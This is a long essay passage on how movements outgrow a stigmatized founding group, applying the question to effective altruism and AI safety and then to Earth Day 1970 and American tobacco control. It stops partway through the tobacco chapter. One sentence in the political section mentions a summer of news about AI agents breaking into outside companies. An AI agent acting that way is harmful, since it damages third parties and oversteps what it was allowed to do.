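# How movements have broadened beyond a stigmatized founding group, and what this shows for AI safety

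## Effective altruism's reputation and the problem of a stigmatized founding group

Social movements tend to start with a few people who have time, money and an unusual conviction. They set up the first organizations, and outsiders' opinion of them soon affects outsiders' opinion of the cause. This founding constituency, which at first supplies most of the movement's people, money and ideas, can become a liability when others who share its concern stay away to avoid being associated with it. Some movements have overcome this by broadening, as new groups joined with enough members or authority that the founders no longer defined the movement. American environmentalism, tobacco control and the campaign against abortion all did this in some form.

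AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, now has a stigmatized founding group. Its early funders and advocates came largely from effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement whose reputation has been damaged by a huge fraud, a boardroom fight and, in 2026, a campaign by the US administration.

### From malaria nets to AI

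Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good, and acting on the answer. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. The philosopher Peter Singer had argued for EA's moral premise in a 1972 essay, which held that distance does not weaken the duty to help people in need. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls that the Oxford students found some charities to be hundreds of times more effective than others. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the $2.6 billion donors have sent to its recommended organizations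 will save more than 340,000 lives.

Arithmetic led effective altruists from malaria nets to AI. They rank causes by how large, neglected and tractable they are, and give equal weight to people wherever they live. Many also give equal weight to people whenever they live, a view called longtermism. If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, and very few health programs can compete with that. A leader from *The Economist*, which *Hindustan Times* ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, objects that nobody can estimate such quantities within tolerable margins of error, and that in a crude calculation even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today.

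The objection to the arithmetic is fair, but the case for AI safety doesn't depend on that arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at a few percent within the coming decades has reason enough to worry about people alive today, without counting trillions of future people. So people can support the cause without accepting its founders' philosophy, and if they couldn't, there would be little point in asking how AI safety might outgrow its founders.

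This reasoning led effective altruists to fund AI work and take jobs in it. The two donors whose names recur are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Moskovitz gave through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which reportedly donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Donors from the movement also helped finance Anthropic's founding (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) describes how effective altruists used this money to build their own network of AI safety nonprofits, forecasting centers, conferences and web forums. Many adherents went to work at the leading AI companies.

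They did not invent the worry, though. Singer points out that Alan Turing, the father of computer science, raised it in the 1950s. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Neither he nor Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award, came to the subject through effective altruism, although the safety nonprofit Bengio launched in 2025 took money from Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. So calling AI safety an offshoot of EA is roughly right about who paid for the early institutions, but the idea itself came from elsewhere.

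### Two scandals and a political campaign

Until late 2022 the movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. EA had argued from early on that a talented person might do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity, and Bankman-Fried seemed to prove it. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

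The second blow came that same month, November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board abruptly fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. By Semafor's count, three of the six board members had deep ties to effective altruism. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had clear ties, having held posts in organizations at the center of the movement. The third, Adam D'Angelo, had weaker ones. He had mainly worked with Moskovitz and sat on the board of his software company. These ties don't establish that EA ideas caused the firing. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that an outside law firm had attributed it to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety. But by then the public had already linked the firing to EA. Even Tallinn told Semafor that the world should not rely on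 voluntary governance schemes of this kind.

Until then, the damage was mostly to EA's reputation within technology and philanthropy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made it political. In November 2025 he argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of organizations that depended on EA money. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of AI or a moratorium, and had traced much of their funding to a handful of donors who had together given more than $1 billion. Sacks also cited polls in which the Chinese public was far more optimistic about AI than the American public.

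The claim about funding is broadly sound. Open Philanthropy disputed the description of its work as doom-mongering but was open about funding work on AI risk. The claim that this funding shaped public opinion is much weaker, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides one foundation's grants. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, not the issues the billionaires talk about. His reply was a good one in 2025 but is now a little less convincing, because by September 2026 Forlini could cite a poll in which most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By then, however, people had also seen a summer of news about AI agents breaking into outside companies.

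The campaign of September 2026 grew out of that news. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and other heads of AI companies agreed with him. DataRepublican, who took part in the campaign, recounts in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* how right-wing users of X then suspected a coordinated operation, began tracing the finances of nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models, and kept running into the label "effective altruism". The account is a useful record of how the label got attached, though it is partisan, and shared funding doesn't prove coordination.

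The administration took it up within a week. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Trump's own attacks went beyond effective altruists. In posts that Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reproduces, he grouped people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, called it all a hoax, and suggested that the people behind it would turn out to be working for somebody hostile to the United States.

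Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating inside the White House and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. A political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House wrote the memo, though some later coverage calls it a White House memo. The adviser described effective altruism as cultish, accused it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and placed Amodei at its foundation. Amodei has said he isn't a member.

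EA also faces hostility from outside the political right. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. On the left, the complaint is about wealth. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* presents the philosophy, especially longtermism, as giving moral permission to the very rich, though it grants that humbler adherents often fund worthy projects.

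The movement's leaders replied in November 2026, in an AFP report that Khaleej Times published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). "We're on an up right now," said Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointing to attendance at a conference in New York in October. The Centre's own count gives this some support, since participation in its programs rose by 20 to 25 percent in 2025 after two years of moderate decline. But those figures measure how many people a core organization reaches, not what outsiders think, and they mostly predate the September attacks. Robinson also said that it is false to equate EA with AI safety, since global health has for years received much more of the money.

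AI safety is also separating from EA. Olvera (2026), writing as an insider in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that AI safety now has its own recruitment programs and that many people join out of concern about AI and its risks, not because of EA, though she doesn't give a number.

### How discredit spreads and how goals move

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the standard account of why effective altruists' reputation should matter to people who merely share a cause with them. In *Stigma* (1963) he observed that discredit spreads from a stigmatized person to people seen as connected to them, such as an ex-convict's daughter or a mental patient's spouse. He called this courtesy stigma, but it is more commonly called stigma by association. The term also covers organizations and causes, a small stretch beyond Goffman's own material. The memo about Amodei is close to a textbook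 case. According to Curi and Caputo, its author lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds without directly tying any of them to Amodei. The author also names Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, and calls these ties "The Anthropic knot".

Goffman held that a stigma depends on the audience, so the same trait can discredit a person with one group and go unnoticed by another. EA's left-leaning membership hurts it with Republicans, while its billionaires hurt it with readers of The New Republic, and no single change will satisfy both. Goffman also noticed that people tend to avoid the stigmatized, or break off ties with them, to protect themselves. AI companies have done this, as when OpenAI told a journalist two months before the crisis of 2023 that none of its board members were effective altruists.

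Cutting ties doesn't bring in anyone new, however. The usual starting point on recruitment is a 1986 paper by David Snow and colleagues on what they called frame alignment. A frame is an account of what is wrong, who is harmed and who should act. Snow's group had done fieldwork among peace activists, neighborhood associations and two religious movements, and they distinguished four ways a movement connects its frame to the outlook of people it wants to recruit. A hypothetical campaign against a dam, started by fish biologists, can illustrate all four.

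- In frame bridging, the biologists find people who already agree with them but whom nobody has contacted, say the members of an angling club.
- In frame amplification they keep the message and make it more vivid, by appealing to something the audience already values, such as pride in the local river.
- Frame extension adds concerns that were incidental to the original aim and matter to the recruits. The campaign now also talks about farmers who will lose their land.
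- Frame transformation replaces the old account with a new one, so that the dam becomes a story about a corrupt utility, and the fish are hardly in it.

Further down the list, the campaign can reach people who are further from the founders, but it also moves further from what the founders wanted. For example, a farmer who joined over land may be content with compensation, even though the fish would still be gone.

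Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash had worked on this second half of the problem twenty years earlier. Sociologists of the time had taken a gloomy model from Max Weber and Robert Michels, in which a movement organization acquires paid officials, the officials come to care most about keeping the organization alive, and its goals soften until they offend nobody. Zald and Ash (1966) replied that this happens only under some conditions. Much depends on how the organization recruits. An inclusive organization asks little of its members, who keep their other loyalties, so it has to adapt when their sentiments change or a rival group competes for them. An exclusive one demands a great deal and can keep its goals for longer, but it stays small. In the chapters that follow, mission drift means a change in a movement's goals that its original purpose did not call for. The term does not cover changes made for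 good reasons, such as when the first goals have been met or have turned out to be harmful.

Together, the two papers suggest that extending a movement's frame and making membership easy reduce the founding group's stigma but also expose the mission to pressure. The historical cases are meant to test this hypothesis.

### Five kinds of liability

"Stigmatized" is too broad a term for comparing those cases, because founders can burden a movement in different ways, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. Five such problems come up repeatedly. Critics have alleged all five against effective altruism, though the evidence for them is very uneven.

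The movement's best-documented liability is its narrow social base. In its own 2024 survey, 68.8 percent of respondents were men, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32.4. Seventy percent leaned left and 4.5 percent leaned right. The 2,078 respondents chose to take part, and the movement's true composition is unknown because it has no membership roll, but self-selection is very unlikely to account for all of the difference between these figures and the US population. Recruitment can also fix this liability more directly than the others.

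EA also has a reputation for moralizing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and others have long accused EA's wealthy donors of believing that they alone know how to give. These are opponents' characterizations and don't measure what the public thinks. The doctrine is demanding, though, and close to half of the survey's respondents were vegan or vegetarian. The leader in *The Economist* makes a more serious version of the charge, arguing that plenty of effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI. A movement in this position needs a different messenger, meaning the person or body from whom the public hears its claims.

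Trump's posts insinuate disloyalty, and the memo's line about foreigners makes the suspicion explicit. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, has likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. The one fact behind the suspicion of disloyalty is that effective altruists value a foreigner's life as much as a compatriot's and give accordingly. That is very different from serving a foreign power, and neither Trump's posts nor the reported parts of the memo contain evidence that they do so, though such suspicion can do damage even without evidence.

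A cause has a sectarian identity when outsiders think it belongs to one creed. In 2023, Semafor documented a closed circle in EA, in which the same people funded, staffed and sat on the boards of each other's organizations and had little contact with older civil society groups working on the harms of automated systems. That is a consequential clique, but the New York Post's label, "wacky cult", fits badly with a movement that has no leader or official spokesperson and whose members quarrel in public. Olvera notes, for example, that MacAskill himself was disappointed by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book by AI pessimists.

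Finally, court records document actual wrongdoing, but they concern Bankman-Fried and FTX. They don't establish that the AI safety organizations that took his money knew where it came from. The OpenAI affair belongs in a different category, because a board has the power to dismiss a chief executive, however clumsily it does so. Still, wrongdoing is the hardest of the five to live down, because better messengers and more varied members don't change what happened.

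Each historical case in the following chapters has its own mixture of these, and three questions apply to all of them. The first is who joined. Newcomers broaden a movement only if they bring numbers the founders lacked or hold positions from which they can overrule the founders, so a longer list of endorsements is not enough. The second is whether the message held, meaning that the coalition's public demands stayed few, stable and common to all its members. The third is whether the mission changed, which can be judged by comparing the movement's demands before and after the newcomers arrived and checking whether its original purpose required the difference. A movement can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, it may draw large crowds but lose its demand, or keep the demand's wording while new members use it to mean something else.

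## Earth Day 1970 and the handover to local organizers

On April 22, 1970, about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a nationwide series of teach-ins, marches and litter cleanups. The existing conservation groups had only one of the five liabilities, a narrow social base. They weren't stigmatized, but few people outside their circle had much reason to join them.

### Conservation before 1970

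The fullest account of what changed is *The Genius of Earth Day* (2013), by the environmental historian Adam Rome. Most active members of the groups he describes were hunters and fishermen, according to a review of the book on the history site Bunk, and the Sierra Club had conditions for admission. In the opening chapter, available from Macmillan as *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, Rome writes that the old groups concentrated on wildlife and wilderness and left air pollution largely to single-issue organizations such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles. Few organizations worked on both rural and urban problems.

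This division of labor made some sense. A group founded to protect ducks or a mountain valley had no obvious reason to work on car exhaust in a city, where the harm was to people's lungs and there was no wilderness left to save. Michael McCloskey, who became the Sierra Club's executive director in 1969, recalls in *Taking Over as Environmentalism Takes Off* (2005) that the club had been "solely focused on conserving nature". Conservationists' main dispute was whether to manage natural resources for use or to protect nature for its own sake, and people who lived with smog had no stake in it.

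### Five groups with their own reasons

Rome argues that five groups made Earth Day possible, each of which had become more worried about the environment during the 1950s and 1960s.

Liberal Democrats came to the environmental cause through economics. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith were asking what liberalism should offer a country that was already rich. Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that private wealth had outrun public goods, so that a family could buy an air-conditioned car but had to picnic beside a polluted stream. Neither man was a noted conservationist, but their argument gave Democrats a reason to spend public money on clean air and water. As late as 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower had vetoed a clean-water bill, calling water pollution "a uniquely local blight". President Lyndon Johnson went on to sign almost 300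 conservation and beautification measures.

Nuclear fallout drew scientists into environmental politics. Atomic tests in the Southwest contaminated dairy pastures, and the biologist Barry Commoner was appalled that they continued with so little public discussion. In 1958 he and a group of St. Louis women founded a committee that asked parents to send in baby teeth for radioactivity testing. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the dangers of pesticides, then made it harder for other biologists to stay out of politics.

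Middle-class women did much of the local work. Hazel Henderson built up New York's Citizens for Clean Air by handing leaflets to mothers in the park while she was out with her baby daughter. The group soon had more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. The League of Women Voters brought almost forty labor, municipal and conservation groups into a campaign for clean water. Most of these activists called themselves housewives, and pollution threatened things women were then expected to look after, such as their children's milk and the tap water.

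Young people came to environmentalism late and were divided over it. The counterculture looked to nature for a more authentic life, but the student radicals of the New Left had little interest in the environment for most of the 1960s. Some of them changed their minds after an oil well fouled the coast at Santa Barbara in January 1969, or after reports that American forces were spraying defoliants in Vietnam.

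Rome's last group is the conservationists, who already had established organizations and sometimes used them to raise new issues. David Brower, McCloskey's predecessor at the Sierra Club, invited the biologist Paul Ehrlich to write *The Population Bomb*, which had sold almost a million copies by Earth Day.

Rome chose these groups with hindsight, and they overlap, but his account doesn't require any of them to have converted as a whole. His earlier article, *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome 2003), makes much the same case for liberals, women and young critics. Rome grants there that the environment was never the main concern of most people in any of the three groups, but a committed minority in each was enough.

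These minorities lacked a common subject. Rome says no one spoke of an "environmental movement" before the planning for Earth Day began. The event persuaded many Americans that smog, sprawl, fallout, pesticides and vanishing wilderness all belonged to one "environmental crisis". This was frame bridging for a woman already fighting smog, who needed no persuading and only had to meet people fighting the other problems. For the old conservation groups it was frame extension, because they now had to treat sewage and exhaust as their concern too.

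### How Nelson gave the event away

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had tried for years to interest Congress in the environment. In September 1969, after reading about the campus teach-ins on the Vietnam War, he vowed to organize a nationwide environmental teach-in for the following spring. According to Rome's essay for the blog Process History, Fred Dutton, a veteran Democratic operative, advised Nelson to direct the event from Washington and pick potential organizers at 40 institutions. Nelson rejected the plan because he did not think the teach-in could be an extension of his own will.

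He took a Republican congressman from California, Pete McCloskey (no relation of the Sierra Club's director), as co-chair, which helped keep the event from looking like a Democratic project. A small national office under Denis Hayes, a graduate student, coordinated the event. Rome recalled in a radio interview, Living on Earth's *Earth Day* (2026), that the staff were in their twenties and had all worked in the antiwar, civil rights or feminist movements, but only one had environmental experience. They found "teach-in" too academic and asked the advertising man Julian Koenig for alternatives, one of which was "Earth Day". Hayes later said that the United Auto Workers was the largest contributor. The union also printed and mailed the organizers' materials, even those that attacked cars.

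The national office promoted the day, put out a newsletter and sent material to people who asked for it. Local organizers decided the rest, including what counted as an environmental problem, whether to invite speakers from industry, and whether to protest or to teach. Most formed a group just for the occasion. In an article from the University at Buffalo (2020), Rome compares the local organizers to small business owners rather than franchisees. Students in Springfield, Illinois, held a funeral procession for the "dead Earth" and delivered petitions to the state capitol. Earth Day in Fairbanks, Alaska, included talks about a proposed oil pipeline. New York closed part of Fifth Avenue to cars.

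Rome counts more than 12,000 events, including teach-ins at roughly 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools. KCRW's *The History of Earth Day* reports more than 35,000 speakers, including about two-thirds of Congress. The total of 20 million participants is less certain. It is about a tenth of the population at the time, not the eighth that Rome sometimes gives. Because so many events were in schools, a large share of the participants were presumably pupils whose teachers had arranged the day for them.

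The established conservation groups had little to do with this. McCloskey admits that the Sierra Club doubted its expertise in mass demonstrations and didn't identify with the counterculture. It let its chapters take part and hastily put together a book of essays, *Ecotactics*, which sold more than 400,000 copies. So the founding groups never decided to open themselves up to newcomers. Nelson, who had no membership to protect, gave newcomers a way to join the cause without going through the clubs.

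### Growth before and after

Earth Day might have been a result of a movement that was already growing, rather than the cause of that growth. The membership figures give this objection some support. The table shows counts by the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, as they appear in UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*.

| Group | Earlier count | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 20,000 (1959) | 113,000 | 165,000 |
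| Audubon Society | 41,000 (1962) | 81,500 | 400,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 27,000 (1962) | 54,000 | 50,000 |
| National Wildlife Federation | 271,000 (1966) | 540,000 | 818,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 52,000 (1966) | 53,600 | 52,000 |

Only the Sierra Club grew severalfold before 1970. Membership in three other groups about doubled, and membership in the Izaak Walton League, an anglers' organization, hardly changed. Rome's figures for the Sierra Club differ somewhat from Sale's, but they also show its membership tripling between 1965 and 1970, or growing about 25 percent a year. McCloskey puts its growth at 23 percent in 1969, nearly 30 percent in 1970 and 23 percent in 1971. Growth in 1970, the year of Earth Day, was therefore only slightly above the trend. McCloskey credits much of the surge to the press coverage that built up in the months before the event, so the preparations may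 account for some of the earlier growth, but not for growth as early as 1966.

McCloskey also believes that groups prospered by embracing the new issues, and says the Izaak Walton League never did and so never grew. Sale's membership figures for the 1970s don't support this. The Audubon Society, which McCloskey himself says kept its focus on conservation, grew almost fivefold, while his own club, which took on everything, grew by less than half.

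The laws raise the same difficulty. Earth Day is usually credited with three acts of Congress, on clean air (1970), clean water (1972) and endangered species (1973), and with the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Richard Nixon set up by the end of 1970. But Congress had already passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to document the environmental effects of their proposals, in December 1969. Nixon sent Congress a special message on the environment in February 1970, more than two months before Earth Day. McCloskey attributes this to electoral rivalry, because Nixon expected to face Senator Edmund Muskie in 1972, and Muskie had been working for years on bills to curb air and water pollution. Federal action therefore began before Earth Day, but Earth Day very likely made the later laws stronger or quicker to pass by showing politicians of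 both parties how many voters cared.

These objections apply less to Rome's most distinctive claim, because it concerns Earth Day's long-term effects. He argues that thousands of local people learned to settle divisive questions, raise money and find allies during months of planning, then used those skills for decades. Walt Pomeroy, a geology student who led a river cleanup in Albion, Michigan, founded a statewide confederation of student environmental groups and later became a regional vice president of the Audubon Society. Rome talked with dozens of former organizers and was impressed by how many were still active. But a historian looking for organizers forty years later will most easily find those who stayed in the field, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Pomeroy might also have had the same career without Earth Day.

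### Rain as a natural experiment

Two economists found a way around part of this problem. Towns that cared about the environment probably held better Earth Days, so it would prove little to compare lively towns with dull ones. Rain on one particular Wednesday, however, has hardly anything to do with a town's politics. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, therefore compared places that had unusually wet weather on April 22, 1970 with places that did not, and looked at what had become of them over the next two decades. Few people marked Earth Day again until 1990, so later celebrations don't confuse the comparison. In simplified form, they estimated

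y = α + φr + controls + error

where y is the outcome in a community years later, r is how far its rainfall on Earth Day departed from the local average for that date, and φ is the effect of the rain. The controls varied between versions and included income, education, race and region.

Hungerman and Moorthy measured attitudes with the General Social Survey, which between 1977 and 1993 asked Americans whether the country was spending too little, about the right amount or too much on the environment. Among the 5,161 respondents who had been under 20 on Earth Day, one standard deviation more rain that day (about 4 millimeters) was associated with 0.08 standard deviations more opposition to spending. They compare the effect of one millimeter to that of growing a year older. Places with more rain on Earth Day also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the following two decades (0.086 standard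 deviations) and more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s (0.13).

To check that they hadn't just found a pattern in the weather, they repeated the analysis with rainfall from about 500 other April days between 1968 and 1990. Only 1 or 2 percent of those days gave results as strong as Earth Day's for young people's attitudes and for congenital abnormalities. For carbon monoxide the share was 8 percent, above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. They found no clear effect on attitudes across respondents of all ages.

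The finding on young people's attitudes is the most believable of the three, but it's unclear how the rain affected them. The best available survey, of 1,308 young adults in 1973, includes only 48 who reported joining a demonstration, protest march or sit-in in 1970. In those limited data, 4 millimeters of rain lowered participation by a little under one percentage point. The same amount of rain moved the average answer about spending by roughly 0.05 on a scale from one to three. If lower attendance were the only cause, each young person whom the rain kept away would have had to shift by about five points, but the largest possible shift is two. Either the survey misses most of the lost participation, which is quite possible because many people wouldn't call a cleanup a demonstration, or the rain also spoiled the events for those who came and reduced local publicity. The finding on birth defects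 is harder to accept because rain in 1970 would most likely have affected a birth in 1985 through local pollution, and the pollution result is the weakest of the three.

Comparing wet and dry counties also misses any effect that Earth Day had on the whole country, such as its effect on Congress, because it reached both alike. The comparison misses the effect of the planning too, because organizers in rainy towns had planned for just as many months as organizers in sunny ones. The study is good evidence that the day itself had a lasting effect on schoolchildren, but it doesn't show whether the planning trained a generation of activists.

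### What loose control cost

Kirkus Reviews notes that Nelson set no overall agenda or single national objective. His staff chose not to hold a central event such as a march on Washington. Speakers had no common message and disagreed about whether the fault lay with capitalism, the Judeo-Christian tradition or just weak laws. McCloskey remembers a huge meeting in Ann Arbor early in 1970 where students cheered the most provocative speaker and booed Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, because he sounded tame.

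A deeper split opened afterwards between the Sierra Club, which wanted the government to confront polluters, and many of the campus activists, who dismissed this as a "power strategy" and wanted people to live more simply and consume less. McCloskey, who thought voluntary thrift useful but insufficient, recalls newcomers telling him first that colored paper napkins were unacceptable and then that all paper napkins were. Students also soon turned to other issues. Hardly anyone came to McCloskey's last Earth Day speech of the year, at Tulane University in mid-May, by which time the United States had invaded Cambodia and National Guardsmen had shot and killed students at Kent State University.

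In the University at Buffalo article, Rome defends the looseness, arguing that the movement was broader because people could choose the problems that mattered in their own towns. He is probably right about 1970, but the movement was also lucky in its timing. Muskie and others in Congress were already working on pollution bills, so a crowd that asked only for something to be done could still get specific laws. Without such allies, a movement would have had to write its own demands, and this one would have struggled to agree on them.

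The Sierra Club's mission did change, mostly by addition. McCloskey says that its agenda "grew a hundredfold" almost overnight, to cover public health, energy, transportation and population. The staff now had to divide their time between wilderness and many other causes, but the club kept up its older fights, including a lawsuit that helped stop Walt Disney Productions from building a ski resort in a Sierra Nevada valley.

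The newcomers far outnumbered the old members and included both Republicans and Democrats, at a time when the environment was not yet a partisan issue. They were less varied in race and class. Rome describes the women who carried the local campaigns as overwhelmingly white and well educated, and most had husbands in white-collar or professional jobs. Many in the New Left dismissed the cause as a diversion from social justice, and communities of color had so little part in setting its priorities that they later built their own movement. Some Earth Day events were exceptions, including one in Albuquerque where some 300 demonstrators, led by a rider on horseback and a mariachi band, marched through one of the city's poorest neighborhoods to a sewage plant to show who had to live with the pollution.

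## Tobacco control's move from moral reform to medicine and parents

Unlike the conservation clubs of the 1960s, which had a narrow base but few enemies, the first Americans to campaign against cigarettes had a reputation for moralizing that helped to ruin their movement. By 1927 the states had repealed every general ban on cigarettes that these reformers had won. A second campaign began in the 1960s, against a far bigger industry, and today fewer than one American adult in ten smokes. Its leaders took almost nothing from the first movement. They used different messengers, and they later shifted their focus from the harm smoking does to smokers to the harm it does to bystanders, and then to children.

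### Lucy Page Gaston's crusade

Cigarettes were a novelty in the 1880s, when most Americans who used tobacco chewed it or smoked pipes and cigars. The historian Cassandra Tate writes in *Antismoking Movement Before 1950* that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were among the first to smoke machine-made cigarettes, which made middle-class reformers distrust the habit. One of these reformers was Lucy Page Gaston, an Illinois schoolteacher and journalist who had belonged to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which fought alcohol. In December 1899 she founded the Anti-Cigarette League of America. By 1901 it claimed 300,000 members, most of them schoolchildren, and had the backing of the temperance union, the YMCA and the Salvation Army.

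By Tate's count, fifteen states banned cigarettes at some point between 1893 and 1921, and the League helped pass many of these laws. Illinois, Gaston's own state, passed a ban in 1907, after she had sat through years of legislative sessions in Springfield. The ban never took effect. According to a profile of Gaston in Chicago magazine, a judge ruled that the legislature could not prohibit cigarettes in a law titled only as an act to "regulate" them.

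Some of the reformers' health claims have held up, including the link to heart disease and emphysema. But they worried mainly that a boy who smoked would go on to drink, and from there to drugs, gambling and crime. Eugenicists added that tobacco was a "race poison" that would weaken Americans of Anglo-Saxon stock. The League's evidence was often poor, such as a pamphlet's story of a leech that died after feeding on a young smoker's arm.

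An argument about character fails once admirable people take up the vice, as happened when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Congress had cigarettes put in soldiers' rations, and Gaston's former allies, the YMCA and the Salvation Army, helped hand them out. Many reformers reasoned that soldiers who had cigarettes were less likely to seek drink or prostitutes. Gaston called it "the greatest folly" and lost much of her remaining support. A sister-in-law of General Pershing, the American commander in Europe, asked why the boys couldn't smoke in peace.

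The League then forced her out. Chicago magazine dates this to August 1921, though Tate says she resigned under pressure in 1918. The League's chairman called her "a good old soul" but too radical, since she didn't even want the board to smoke, and many of its members did. The board preferred to teach children about the dangers of smoking without trying to outlaw it for adults.

Enforcing the bans made them look ridiculous. In February 1923, police in Salt Lake City arrested four prominent businessmen, including a former US Senate candidate, for smoking after-dinner cigars in a café. *The Cigarette Ban of the 1920s Caused an Uproar* (Reeve, 1995) describes the crowd that packed a theater to condemn the "freak" law, which the legislature repealed that year. In Kansas, the last state to repeal its ban, merchants had kept selling cigarettes at high prices, according to the Kansas Historical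 Society.

The collapse had causes besides moralism. Tate gives more weight to money than to the tobacco lobby, because national Prohibition had ended the states' revenue from alcohol taxes and cigarette taxes could replace it. The temperance groups were also busy defending Prohibition. Despite their reputation for futility, the bans seem to have done some good while they lasted. *Early Cigarette Prohibition During War and Peace* (Fung, Hoehn-Velasco and Pesko, 2025) used a 1950s survey of veterans to compare states that repealed their bans at different times. It found that repeal raised the share of men who took up smoking before the age of 20 or 25 by over 13 percent. But the bans had too few supporters to survive, and only the laws against selling to minors outlasted the decade.

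### The evidence of 1950 and after

For the next thirty years hardly anyone campaigned against cigarettes, and medical researchers took over the case against them. In 1950 three teams published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. The best known are by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. All three were case-control studies, which compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

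Doll and Hill interviewed hospital patients, mainly in London. Among 649 men with lung cancer, two had never smoked. Among 649 men with other diseases, 27 had never smoked. The odds of having smoked were therefore about 14 times as high in the men with lung cancer:

(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

Doll and Hill next asked people about their smoking first and then recorded who died, because skeptics might still object that sick men misremember their habits or that hospital patients are an unusual comparison group. In 1951 they wrote to the doctors on the British medical register, and about 40,000 sent back usable replies. By 1956 the annual death rate from lung cancer among the men was 0.07 per thousand for nonsmokers and 1.66 per thousand for those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. They had chosen doctors because the register made them easy to trace, but it also meant that doctors were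 reading about deaths in their own profession.

Such findings reached the public slowly until March 1962, when the Royal College of Physicians of London, a body not known for agitation, published a report. Berridge's *Medicine and the Public*, a history of that report, shows that the report's committee decided in 1960 to address the public, although the College usually wrote for doctors. The committee also chose to leave out air pollution, partly because the evidence was of another kind and might distract readers, and partly because people could avoid the dangers of smoking but not those of dirty air. This approach treated smoking as a matter of informed personal choice, not as the sin Gaston had considered it, and left out people who breathed other people's smoke.

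### How Luther Terry chose his committee

In the United States, four health organizations, including the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association, wrote to President John F. Kennedy in June 1961 to ask for a national commission on smoking. The administration did little for almost a year. At a televised press conference in May 1962, a reporter asked Kennedy about smoking. Kennedy joked that the stock market was in enough difficulty already and promised an answer later. Two weeks after that, his surgeon general, Luther Terry, announced an expert committee.

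The government had in a sense already answered the committee's question. Terry's predecessor, Leroy Burney, had stated in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as one cause of lung cancer, and in 1959 that smoking was the main reason lung cancer was increasing. Few people had paid attention. Terry could add little to the science, but he could find people whose verdict would be much harder to dismiss.

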